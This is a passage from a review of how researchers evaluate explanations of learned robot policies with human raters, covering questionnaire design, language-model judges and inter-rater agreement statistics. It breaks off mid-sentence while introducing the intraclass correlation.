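# Human evaluation of explanations of learned robot policies: rater agreement and the effect of causal explanations

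## Robot policies, explanations and ways to judge them

A robot policy is the rule by which a robot chooses an action from what it observes. Programmers write some policies by hand, and robots learn others through training. Nobody has written down the reasons for a learned policy's actions, which makes it harder for people to work beside the robot or supervise it. Researchers have built many methods for explaining learned policies, and they test the results on people. They sometimes ask people to score a policy or an explanation on a scale, and different people often give the same item different scores. They also ask people to predict what the robot will do next and check the answers. A causal explanation names something that made a difference to the robot's action. It should help people make such predictions, and a modest number of experiments have tested whether it does.

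### Hand-written and learned policies

*What Would I Do If...?* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà) sets out the full policy of a robot that spent four days in the entrance hall of a university building, trying to get people to talk to it. Software attached to a camera gives each person in view two values. The confidence value measures the confidence that it has detected a human figure, and the engagement value depends on the person's distance and on whether the person and the robot are looking at each other. The robot multiplies the two values. If the highest product is above a threshold, the robot looks at that person with a happy expression and waves. Otherwise, it looks straight ahead and addresses nobody in particular. If nobody is in view, it does nothing.

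Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Person A, with a confidence of 0.9 and an engagement of 0.8, scores 0.72. Person B, with a confidence of 0.95 and an engagement of 0.4, scores 0.38, so the robot waves at A. If A had looked away and dropped to an engagement of 0.3, A would have scored 0.27. B would then have had the higher score, but the robot would have waved at neither because both scores were below the threshold. Anyone who has the rule and the numbers can work this out by hand.

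A policy π takes a state *s*, the description of the situation available to the robot at that moment, and returns an action *a* = π(*s*). A learned policy has the same form, but a training algorithm produces it. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward, a number given after each action, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In imitation learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy until its actions resemble recorded ones, usually a person's.

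Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026), in *HiBRIDGE*, trained a policy for a problem similar to the greeting robot's. A robot in a group conversation must decide whether to speak, what kind of remark to make, and whether to address one person or everybody. The input is a list of 158 numbers that describe the last six turns of the conversation and who has spoken to whom so far. Neural networks, which are long chains of weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps in between, turn the list into a choice, with no threshold that someone could look up. Their weights come from labelled transcripts of earlier conversations between people and robots.

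Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning control many of the agents in this literature, from video game players to mobile robots. de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) used one for robot navigation and built a virtual-reality display to explain it, because people may have trouble understanding and predicting where such a robot will go. Vision-language-action models are more general neural networks. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as policies that take camera images and either an instruction in ordinary language or a picture of the goal, and output movements, usually of the robot's hand.

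Decision trees and short programs are easier to read than neural networks. A tree reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, and a program does so through if-else statements or a little arithmetic. Both can be learned. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) starts from a neural network that already performs well, records the states it meets and the actions it takes, and fits a simpler policy to the record. The variants that worked better then let the simpler policy act, add to the record what the network would have done in each state that comes up, and fit the policy again. A learned policy can therefore be quite readable, perhaps more so than a hand-written one with thousands of rules.

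### Performance, readability and explanation

People who fill in a questionnaire about a robot may be judging how well its policy performs, how readable the policy is, or how good an explanation of the policy is. Their answers are hard to interpret without knowing which of these they judged.

Performance is the most familiar of these. Roboticists usually report it as a task success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Sheidlower and colleagues recruited 112 people online, showed them real success rates, descriptions of failures and videos from published robot evaluations, and asked how much they would trust the robot with the task. The participants were given no explanation of why the robots moved as they did. In *ExpressMM* (2026), observers watched a live demonstration of a small mobile robot with an arm, controlled by a vision-language-action model, and answered a questionnaire on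 usefulness, clarity, expressiveness and safety. A high clarity rating in such a study describes the robot's behaviour and is little evidence of whether the observers could have understood the policy.

The readability of the policy itself is usually called simulatability, meaning how well a person can work out the policy's action from its inputs. Kohler and colleagues, following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, distinguish the effort of reproducing one action from the effort of reading the whole policy. A single action of a very deep decision tree is easy to reproduce, because each decision follows only one path, but the whole tree is hard to read. A compact neural network may take less effort to read in full than such a tree.

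Even a tiny policy shows the difference. Kohler and colleagues print one for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. From the car's position *x* and velocity *v*, the policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.630
- push right: −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

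Near the bottom of the valley, at *x* = −0.5, a car rolling left at *v* = −0.02 gets scores of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and pushes left. A car rolling right at the same speed pushes right. Higher up the left slope, at *x* = −1.0, a car rolling left at −0.02 pushes right, so the car does not always push the way it is rolling. A reader can work out each action with a minute's arithmetic but needs much longer to find the pattern behind the actions.

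Love and colleagues define an explanation as an explicit statement of the reasons for a decision. Their robot gave its explanations in sentences, such as that it had tried to get Person A to talk because A was looking at it. Other explanations are pictures, such as the display by de Heuvel and colleagues, which highlights the objects that most influenced the robot's choice. A policy that is a decision tree or a short program can serve as its own explanation. A large network needs a separate one, which may not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately reflect what drives the policy. Nigro and colleagues fitted decision trees to imitate their networks' choices, took the path through the trees that led to a given choice, and had a language model, GPT-5.4, put the path into words. Because these texts described the trees' imitation of the networks, the 20 people who rated them online could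 find a text clear and helpful even if it was wrong about the network.

A learned policy can score well and have a readable explanation that still gives a misleading picture of how it works. In the video game Pong, for example, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained neural networks that scored well at the game. They also produced importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influence the action. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing, the networks played no better than random.

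The cause was the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball with a small delay. Its height and the ball's height have a correlation above 0.99, so a policy can do very well by tracking the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues noticed this because they had also trained an agent whose policy was a decision tree over named quantities. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, which was a poor rule even though it was perfectly readable. Someone who saw only the networks' scores would have called them good players, and someone who saw only the maps would probably have called them good explanations, but neither would have expected the collapse.

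Physical robots can also succeed for a reason other than the apparent one. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language-action models by keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction to name a different object within reach. The robots still picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials with one model and 90.8% with the other, and picked up the requested object in 5.8% and 3.3%, respectively. Someone who had watched only the ordinary trials, in which the robot fetches the object named in the instruction, would naturally have said that it fetched the object because it was asked to.

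An experimenter can also separate performance from explanation. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a study with a simulated car on a highway. Each participant received the car's policy as a decision tree, as one of two versions of a text, or as a program, and watched a video in which the car either crashed or reached the finish. The same policy produced both videos, so any difference between the crash group and the finish group must come from the performance they saw.

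### Opinions, predictions and the setting of the test

Researchers collect two kinds of evidence about readability and explanations. They ask people for opinions on a rating scale, such as how much they agree that an explanation was helpful, or they ask people to predict what the policy will do in some state and compare the answer with π(*s*). Nigro and colleagues collected ratings, while Love and colleagues put one prediction question to each of 92 passers-by. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings measure only users' opinions and cannot establish that an explanation works for its purpose, though they see a use for both kinds of evidence. That seems right, but opinions still matter because people may well not read an explanation they dislike, even if those who do read it predict the policy accurately.

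Studies also differ in how close they come to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, drew the distinction that much later work relies on:

- Application-grounded evaluation takes place in the real application, or a part of it, with the people who do that work. Doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, for example.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. They might pick the better of two explanations, state the output that follows from an input, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
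- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It measures a formal stand-in for readability, such as the size of a decision tree.

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, evaluated explanations of a learned driving policy at the first two of these levels. They showed the explanations to an experienced safety driver in a real car on a closed course, then showed the same events to 120 people online. The road test was more realistic but had only one driver, while the online participants had nothing at stake.

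Functionally-grounded evaluation needs no human participants, so it can cover many more policies. Kohler and colleagues measured about 40,000 policies by their size in bytes and by the time a computer needs to calculate one action. They first rewrote the policies as plain step-by-step programs so that no type would benefit from faster software. They found that a more readable policy does not have to perform worse, and that no single type of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. But size in bytes is a guess about what people find hard to read, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such measures mainly where experiments with people have already validated them. Replacing people with AI models is also risky. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) examined whether a robot policy's predicted video of the future helps to explain its failures, using two vision-language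 models instead of the human annotators originally planned. The models' labels were too unreliable to answer the question.

### Why evidence from games and simulators is needed

Few studies combine human participants, a learned policy and a physical robot, and human testing is scarce throughout explainable AI research. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers in the field and confirmed that 128 of them (0.7%) included a study with people. The true share is probably higher, since they checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts used phrases such as "user evaluation", but they point out that even ten times as many would be only 7%. They also cite a survey of explainable reinforcement learning in which 17 of 25 papers had no user testing.

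Studies that put people in front of a robot use small groups. Nigro and colleagues had 12 participants in person, and Sheidlower and colleagues had 14 in the part of their study that used a real arm. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) reports a test in which people guessed a robot's next steering move from rules extracted from a neural network. It describes the test as minimal and calls for more rigorous studies in robot learning.

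Some of the reasons are practical. A learned policy can fail unexpectedly, and a robot arm can hurt someone. Although the 12 participants in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) came to the laboratory, they watched the robot in simulation because some of the methods being compared produced erratic arm motions. Physical trials also require someone to put the objects back after every attempt.

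Games and simulators remove these difficulties and give the experimenter control over every state. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people learned the policies of simulated robots that moved about a small grid, then predicted their actions on new grids. The experimenters disguised the mud and recharging stations as coloured shapes so that participants could not simply guess that a robot would avoid mud. Driving simulators are somewhat closer to robotics. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) had people guide a self-driving car through a simulated city with the help of text, decision trees or feature maps, and *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) compared a tree, two texts and a program as explanations of a self-driving car's policy. With hand-written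 robot rules, the researcher can calculate exactly which change would have altered the action, and so can be sure that the explanation is true before testing whether it helps.

Among such results, failures are more likely than successes to carry over to learned policies on real robots. If an extra sentence in an explanation confuses people about a hand-written greeting rule, it will quite likely confuse them about a neural network too. But people who can predict a rule with one threshold and two numbers may do no better than chance with a policy that has 158 inputs. The review *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (2020) also notes that online tests, which are common in research on human-robot interaction, may differ from meeting the physical robot in ways that confound the comparison.

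## Writing the rating scale

A rating is one person's answer to a particular question about particular material. Before collecting ratings, a researcher has to decide what to show people, what to ask them, how many points the scale will have, what each point will mean, and who will do the rating. If two studies make all these choices differently, their average interpretability ratings aren't meaningfully comparable, even if both are 4 out of 5.

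### What raters see

In *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis showed people the learned policies themselves, which were short programs. A search algorithm had generated them for MicroRTS, a real-time strategy game, and for Karel the Robot, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and puts down or picks up markers. The programs used small special-purpose languages, so participants first read a tutorial and answered review questions. Otherwise, a low rating might have meant only that the rater did not know the language.

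Nigro and colleagues paired each written explanation with a video of the robot in conversation. Each clip lasted 30 to 50 seconds and included up to five earlier turns, so that raters had the same context as the policy. They told the language model writing the explanations to use about 150 words, half on whom the robot addressed and half on what it said, and to mention at most two factors in plain language. This made the comparison fair, since raters could not favor an explanation for being shorter. It probably also made all the explanations fairly clear, leaving little difference for a question about clarity to measure.

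Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, trained policies for four simulated robots and had 57 people rate from video how well the robots carried out tasks such as walking or doing a handstand. For each task, raters read a one-line description and watched four policies in random order, filmed from the same angle and labelled only with letters. The raters saw no code or explanations, so their scores measure the policies' behaviour, not their interpretability.

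### General-purpose questions

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, wrote two questionnaires that other researchers have since adapted to many systems. They separate the goodness of an explanation, which an independent researcher can check without using the system, from users' satisfaction with it. By satisfaction they mean how far users feel that they understand the system after working with it. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight items, shortened here, with "tool" standing for whatever the researcher is explaining:

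1. From the explanation, I understand how the tool works.
2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has sufficient detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the tool.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the tool is.
8. It lets me judge when to trust the tool and when not to.

Their trust scale concerns the tool and does not mention explanations:

1. I am confident in the tool and feel that it works well.
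2. Its outputs are very predictable.
3. It is very reliable, and I can count on it always being correct.
4. I feel safe relying on it for the right answers.
5. It is efficient, in that it works very quickly.
6. I am wary of it.
7. It can do the task better than a novice.
8. I like using it to make decisions.

Both scales run from 5 for "I agree strongly" to 1 for "I disagree strongly". Wariness counts against trust, so the researcher reverses that item, and a 2 becomes a 4. Satisfaction and trust need separate totals because someone who learns from an excellent explanation that a robot often drops things should give high marks for satisfaction and low marks for trust.

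The trust items are also written for people who have considerable experience with the tool. Few people can tell whether a robot is reliable after two short clips, and Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating the questions as people gain experience.

### Questions written for one study

Nigro and colleagues used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and added six statements of their own, slightly reworded here, which fit the robot's two decisions much more closely:

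1. The explanations were clear and understandable.
2. They helped me understand how the robot chose whom to address.
3. They helped me understand its choice of remark.
4. I can now understand the robot's behaviour better.
5. The reasons given were coherent with the robot's choice of person or group.
6. They were coherent with its choice of remark.

The first statement is about a text and the fourth is about a robot, so a person can reasonably agree with only one of them. One of the study's explanations gave two reasons why the robot addressed both people: it had recently spoken to both at once, and the person on the right had been getting more attention than usual. This explanation is clear, but a reader still does not know how much attention is enough, or what the robot would do if only one of the two facts held. Conversely, someone who has worked beside a robot for months may understand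 it well and still find its explanations muddled.

The same text also included the claim that speaking to both people kept attention shared between them. The language model wrote the text from a decision-tree path that contains thresholds on who had spoken and who had been addressed, but nothing about keeping attention shared. The added claim makes the text read better and could well raise its scores for clarity and coherence, but it gives readers a wrong idea of the policy. A rater's agreement with "I can now understand the robot's behaviour better" would not reveal this either, because it records only whether the rater feels they understand, and prediction tests are needed to check whether they do.

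### One score or several

Bashir and colleagues asked raters to give each program a single score from 1 (least interpretable) to 5 (most interpretable). A single question is quick to answer, which suits a study in which people must read several programs. But each rater has to decide what "interpretable" means, and one odd reading of the question changes the whole score. If a scale has several items that measure the same thing, odd answers partly cancel out.

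Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha. If *k* items vary by about the same amount and their average correlation is *r*, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Eight items with an average correlation of 0.43 give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, Cronbach's alpha does not measure agreement between raters. It can be high even when raters disagree completely about an explanation, as long as those who like it give it high marks on every item and those who dislike it give low marks on every item.

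An average can also hide the answer a researcher most needs. Suppose one explanation scores 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 3, 1 and 1 on the eight satisfaction items, and another scores 3 on the first six and 4 on the last two. Both average 3.25. The first is pleasant to read but gives no idea of when the robot will fail, so the second is more useful to a supervisor even though its prose is mediocre. Reporting the item scores alongside the average takes only a few more lines.

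### Borrowed scales

The 2018 paper by Hoffman and colleagues gives little evidence that the Explanation Satisfaction Scale is valid, although Nigro and colleagues describe it as validated. Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped an item about irrelevant details because many respondents found it confusing. It was the only item on which agreeing lowered the explanation's score, so a rater who fully agrees with every remaining item now gives the explanation the highest score.

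The reported Cronbach's alpha is 0.86, and the average correlation between items is 0.71. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.71 would give an alpha of about 0.95, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Both appear with the results from the meeting, so they may describe how people judged the items' importance rather than how users answer them.

Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The version in the paper's appendix has eight items scored from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different one. The bad explanations were sparse and partly false. Most studies need to distinguish between two competent explanations, which is much harder than spotting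 bad ones like these. Hoffman and colleagues did not test the trust scale, and infer its reliability from its resemblance to older scales.

The wording also changed. People at the meeting assessed the item "I understand this explanation", but the final scale has "From the explanation, I understand how the tool works". Raters using the final wording judge a robot rather than a text, so evidence for one wording does not simply carry over to the other.

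Later papers make further changes. *Features of Explainability* (2022) replaces the tool with "the app", and its fifth satisfaction item, as printed, is missing a verb and doesn't make sense. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) uses "the machine learner" and replaces "understand" with "know". For trust, it uses a German version of a different questionnaire and reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.729 for the trust items and 0.684 for the distrust items in its own sample. Checking alpha in the new sample is right because a scale's consistency can change with the translation, the system and the people.

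Researchers should also check that every item applies to their study. An item about whether the explanation shows how to use the robot does not apply to people who only watch it on video. An item about the robot's accuracy may not apply to an explanation of whom the robot addressed. In the study by Nigro and colleagues, the two kinds of explanation averaged 3.59 and 3.34 on the borrowed scale but 4.28 and 4.18 on the study's own statements. Items that did not apply may account for part of that gap.

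### How many points, and what they mean

Hoffman and colleagues took most of their trust items from a questionnaire that used a seven-point scale with labels only at the two ends, and rewrote them with five labelled points. More points allow finer distinctions, but it is hard to find seven phrases that people will read as seven distinct steps. Averaging over many raters makes up for some of the coarseness of a five-point scale, but it does not help when scores cluster near the top. Averages of 4.18 and 4.28 leave little room for one explanation to score higher than another.

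A label such as "I agree somewhat" describes the strength of the rater's agreement and not anything about the explanation. Two people may notice the same faults and still choose different points. Described points tie each number to something that the rater can look for. The scale that Li and colleagues used for their robots is, in shortened form:

- 1: the robot largely fails at the task, or moves very badly
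- 2: it meets few of the requirements, or has substantial problems with its movement
- 3: it does part or most of the task, with noticeable shortcomings
- 4: it does the task, and its movement is generally stable, with minor problems
- 5: it does the task smoothly and stably

Even on this scale, the word "or" lets two different failures get the same score. A robot that completes a handstand while shaking badly can get a 2, and so can one that moves gracefully but does little of what the description required. Li and colleagues wanted a single score for both task and movement, and measured smoothness and foot slip separately by computer. Separate ratings for task and movement would have distinguished the two failures.

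Scales with described points also exist for interpretability, although they were written for language models to use. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) includes a question on comprehensibility in which a 5 means that a user could trace an action through a few intuitive steps. A 3 means that tracing it takes many steps or complicated calculation, and a 1 means that it is hard to trace at all. The three-formula policy for Mountain Car takes few steps to trace but needs arithmetic at each one, so people could argue for a 3 or a 5, but they would at least be using the same definitions.

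### Scores and choices

A researcher can ask people to rank explanations or choose between two instead of scoring them. Nigro and colleagues collected both scores and choices. Half of their explanations came from a hierarchical policy, which first decides between addressing one person and the group and then narrows down the type of remark. The other half came from a flat policy, which makes the whole choice at once. The scores did not differ significantly between the two policies, either on the borrowed scale or on the study's own statements. But when the same 20 people saw both explanations of the same clip side by side, they chose the hierarchical one 45 times out of 80 and the flat one 23 times. They judged both acceptable seven times and neither acceptable five times. The preference for the hierarchical explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

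Direct comparison is probably more sensitive, because raters don't need a consistent idea of what a 4 means. The study cannot prove this, because the question changed along with the format. Raters scored satisfaction and understanding, but when comparing explanations they chose the one that better matched the robot's behaviour.

Asking raters to choose also has drawbacks. The better of two explanations may still be poor, so the "neither" option is worth having. A ranking from one study cannot be compared with a ranking of other policies from another study. With *n* policies there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing every pair of 20 policies takes 190 judgements. Li and colleagues found a reasonable compromise, in which raters could compare all four videos for a task but scored each one separately against the described points, with ties allowed.

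### Who rates

Hoffman and colleagues want researchers who did not build the system to judge the goodness of its explanations, and users of the system to judge their own satisfaction with them. For a policy written as a program, the rater's training matters at least as much. Bashir and colleagues recruited 60 people through one computing department for MicroRTS and 33 through a department in another country for Karel. On a four-point scale of programming experience, the first group rated themselves 1.78 on average and the second 2.68. The averages of 3.9 for a MicroRTS program and 4.0 for a Karel program come from groups with different skills, so the small difference between them is not meaningful.

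Nigro and colleagues recruited raters online and accepted only native English speakers whose earlier work on the platform had an approval rate of at least 99%. Such people answer questionnaires carefully, but they will never have to be near the robot. Some raters in any group will be more severe than others, and clear wording can reduce this difference but not remove it.

### Doing without human raters

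Human ratings are slow and expensive, so several groups have tried to replace them. The cheapest substitutes are two measurements by Kohler and colleagues, who use a policy's calculation time to estimate the effort of working out one action, and its size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it.

Kohler and colleagues collected no new ratings. They compared their results with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Trees also ranked ahead of neural networks on calculation time, but on size, networks sometimes ranked ahead of trees with a similar number of parameters. They count this as a success too, because it fits Lipton's point about compact networks and very deep trees. But if either order confirms the method, comparing trees with networks hardly tests it. Their evidence on program size is better, because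 larger policies of the same type scored worse once they had written the policies out step by step, as the user studies would suggest.

Both measures also leave out things that matter to a reader. For example, replacing an obscure variable name with "distance to wall" makes a program easier to follow but a few bytes longer. To replace human evaluation, the measures would have to predict how readers rate a sample of these same policies, or how quickly and correctly readers work out the actions. The predictions would have to hold across different types of policy as well as within one type.

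Bashir and colleagues built their LINT score on the idea that a policy is interpretable if a plain description of it is enough to rebuild it. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the program and describes its behaviour in ordinary language, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions.
2. A second model checks that the description obeys these rules.
3. A third model, which sees the description but not the program, writes a new program from it.
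4. The researchers run both programs and calculate the share of states in which they choose the same action.

They used GPT-4 for every step and averaged five runs. As a first test, they added useless code to the programs, such as a loop that could start only once the task was over. In MicroRTS, the share of matching actions fell from 0.72 to 0.65 with short additions and 0.58 with longer ones. In Karel, it fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and 0.09, respectively.

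They then compared LINT with their participants' ratings, and with the scores GPT-4 gave when they simply asked it how interpretable each program was.

| Program | LINT (0–1) | Average human rating (1–5) | GPT-4 asked directly (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karel: StairClimber | 0.93 | 4.25 | 0.82 |
| Karel: Maze | 0.63 | 4.03 | 0.58 |
| Karel: TopOff | 0.05 | 3.09 | 0.72 |
| Karel: FourCorners | 0.01 | 2.94 | 0.66 |
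| Karel: Seeder | 0.02 | 2.53 | 0.73 |
| MicroRTS: first program | 0.75 | 3.90 | 0.39 |
| MicroRTS: second program | 0.84 | 3.90 | 0.68 |
| MicroRTS: first, with useless code | 0.71 | 3.40 | 0.64 |
| MicroRTS: second, with useless code | 0.70 | 3.19 | 0.75 |

LINT clearly separates the two Karel programs that people found readable from the three they did not. It is close to zero for all of those three, so it does not reflect the significant difference that people saw between FourCorners and Seeder. In MicroRTS, LINT puts the two original programs 0.08 apart, although people rated them equally. It puts the first program only 0.04 above its obscured version, which people rated half a point lower. LINT's correlation with individual ratings was 0.45 for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS. Bashir and colleagues also asked participants to pick the video that matched each program, and LINT's correlation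 with correct answers was weaker, at 0.20 for Karel and 0.13 for MicroRTS.

LINT therefore looks usable for rough sorting. To replace raters, it would have to detect differences the size of those between training methods, on many more than nine programs. It would also have to work with newer language models. A model much stronger than GPT-4 might ignore useless code and reconstruct programs that people still cannot read, which would push every score towards 1.

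Asking GPT-4 directly worked much worse. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.02 for Karel and −0.16 for MicroRTS, and it scored both obscured programs above the originals. ORCAID is a method that imitates a neural-network policy with a small set of rules, each of which covers one region of the state space and gives the action as a weighted sum. GPT-4's poor results matter here because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models compare these rules with other imitations of the same policies on nine simulated control tasks. They prompted each model to act as a control expert, answer 15 questions on a five-point scale with points 1, 3 and 5 described, justify every score and name a winner.

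All six judges preferred ORCAID to decision trees on seven of the nine tasks and split evenly on the other two. All six also preferred it to rules from Cubist, an older method, on eight tasks and split on the ninth. On Mountain Car, the average scores were 4.3 for ORCAID and 2.1 for the tree.

Describing the points on the scale and requiring justifications are good practice. But several of the 15 questions reward having few regions, parameters or steps, so the average is partly another measure of size. Some of the contrasts were also very easy: in the paper's example from a pendulum task, ORCAID has four regions and the decision tree runs to more than 200 lines. ORCAID was Model A and the method it was compared with was Model B, so any preference for the first option would have helped ORCAID unless the researchers also reversed the order. Six language models trained on much the same text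 may also share mistakes, which makes their unanimity weaker evidence than that of six people.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave the comparison with human judgement to future work. People would need to answer the same questions about the same pairs, including pairs of similar size, with the order varied. The models would only have to come about as close to the human average as one more qualified person would, since individual people do not match it exactly either.

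## Calculating agreement between raters

Suppose three people rate five learned policies for interpretability on a five-point scale. The scores below are invented.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.60 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.60 |
| Rater C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.60 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3.67 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 3.27 |

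Rater B gives every policy one point less than rater A, so they agree on which policies are better and by how much. Rater C has the same average as A but scores four of the five policies differently. For these 15 scores, the agreement coefficients that researchers commonly report range from −0.06 to 0.90, so a reader needs to know which one a paper used.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of comparisons in which two raters gave the same score. Three raters form three pairs, so five policies give 15 comparisons. Only three of these match, so the agreement is 20%. Raters A and B never gave the same score, even though their opinions are similar.

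Raters also agree by chance, and they do so very often when almost every answer is the same. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people marked whether chatbots showed humanlike behaviours. The raters agreed 95.57% of the time on whether a chatbot explicitly referred to a relationship with the user, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.101. Two raters who each answered "yes" at random in 2.5% of cases would agree about 95% of the time.

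Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If *P*ₒ is the observed share of matches between two raters and *P*ₑ is the share that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each score, then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

A and B would match on 20% of policies by chance and actually match on none, so their kappa is −0.25. This is misleading, because they rank the policies identically. Plain kappa ignores the order of the scores, so it counts a 4 and a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5.

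Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It equals 1 − d/e, where d is the average difference between the two raters' scores and e is the average difference expected by chance. A and B differ by 1 point on average, and would differ by 1.4 if B's scores were randomly shuffled among the policies, so their weighted kappa is 1 − 1/1.4 = 0.29. Squaring the differences, which is also common, raises it to 0.68. A paper that reports a weighted kappa should therefore state which weights it used.

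Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa builds each rater's scoring habits into the chance level and so fails to reward raters for using the scale in the same way. The example supports this objection. A and C differ by only 0.8 points on average, less than A and B do, but both pairs have a linear-weighted kappa of 0.29. Because A and C share a standard, they would differ by only 1.12 points on average by chance, and this smaller expected difference offsets their closer scores when kappa is calculated.

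Cohen's kappa is also limited to two raters. Fleiss' kappa allows more, but it treats the scores as unordered categories, so close scores count as full disagreement. In the example it is −0.06. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a student-help chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. They often split between a 1 and a 2, so Fleiss' kappa was also lower than an ordered coefficient there.

### Krippendorff's alpha

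Krippendorff's alpha compares two amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the average squared distance between scores that different raters gave to the same item. *D*ₑ is the average squared distance between any two scores in the table. If scores for the same item differ as much on average as any two scores in the table, *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ is 1 and alpha is 0.

In the example, there are 15 pairs of scores for the same policy, and their squared differences add up to 18, so *D*ₒ = 18/15 = 1.2. All 15 scores form 105 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 284, so *D*ₑ = 284/105 = 2.70. Alpha is 1 − 1.2/2.70 = 0.56.

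This calculation treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Ordinal alpha keeps the order of the scores but doesn't assume equal steps. It defines the distance between two different scores as the number of ratings between them, plus half the number of ratings at each of the two scores. The table has three 2s, four 3s and five 4s, so the distance from 2 to 4 is 1.5 + 4 + 2.5 = 8. Ordinal alpha is 0.59. Treating the scores as unordered categories, with every mismatch equally bad, would give an alpha of 0.01.

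Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. An item with *m* ratings contributes all its pairs, each with a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), so that every rating counts equally. An item with one rating is excluded. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a table of 12 items and four observers in which seven of the 48 ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.74 when the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 when they are treated as ordered scores and 0.85 when they are treated as scores with equal steps between them.

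Alpha is an estimate, and it is less precise when there are few ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend repeatedly resampling the data to find a confidence interval. In their example, five people rated up to 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, and the ordinal alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81.

Alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random error, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out. This limitation matters for questionnaires about explanations. Adding a point to each of B's scores would raise the equal-step alpha from 0.56 to 0.76, so B's severity accounts for much of the disagreement, but a reader could not tell that from the 0.56 alone.

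### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can separate severity from noise. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the policies. The calculation first divides the variation in the table into three parts:

- Policies: the squared distances of the five policy means from the grand mean add up to 4.311. Multiplying by three raters and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of policies) gives a mean square of 3.233.
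- Raters: the squared distances of the three rater means from the grand mean add up to 0.667. Multiplying by five policies and dividing by 2 gives 1.667.
- Residual: all 15 scores have a total squared distance of 18.933 from the grand mean. Policies account for 12.933 of it and raters for 3.333. Dividing the remaining 2.667 by 4 × 2 = 8 gives 0.333.

With MS for a mean square, *n* for the number of policies and *k* for the number of raters, three common forms of the ICC are

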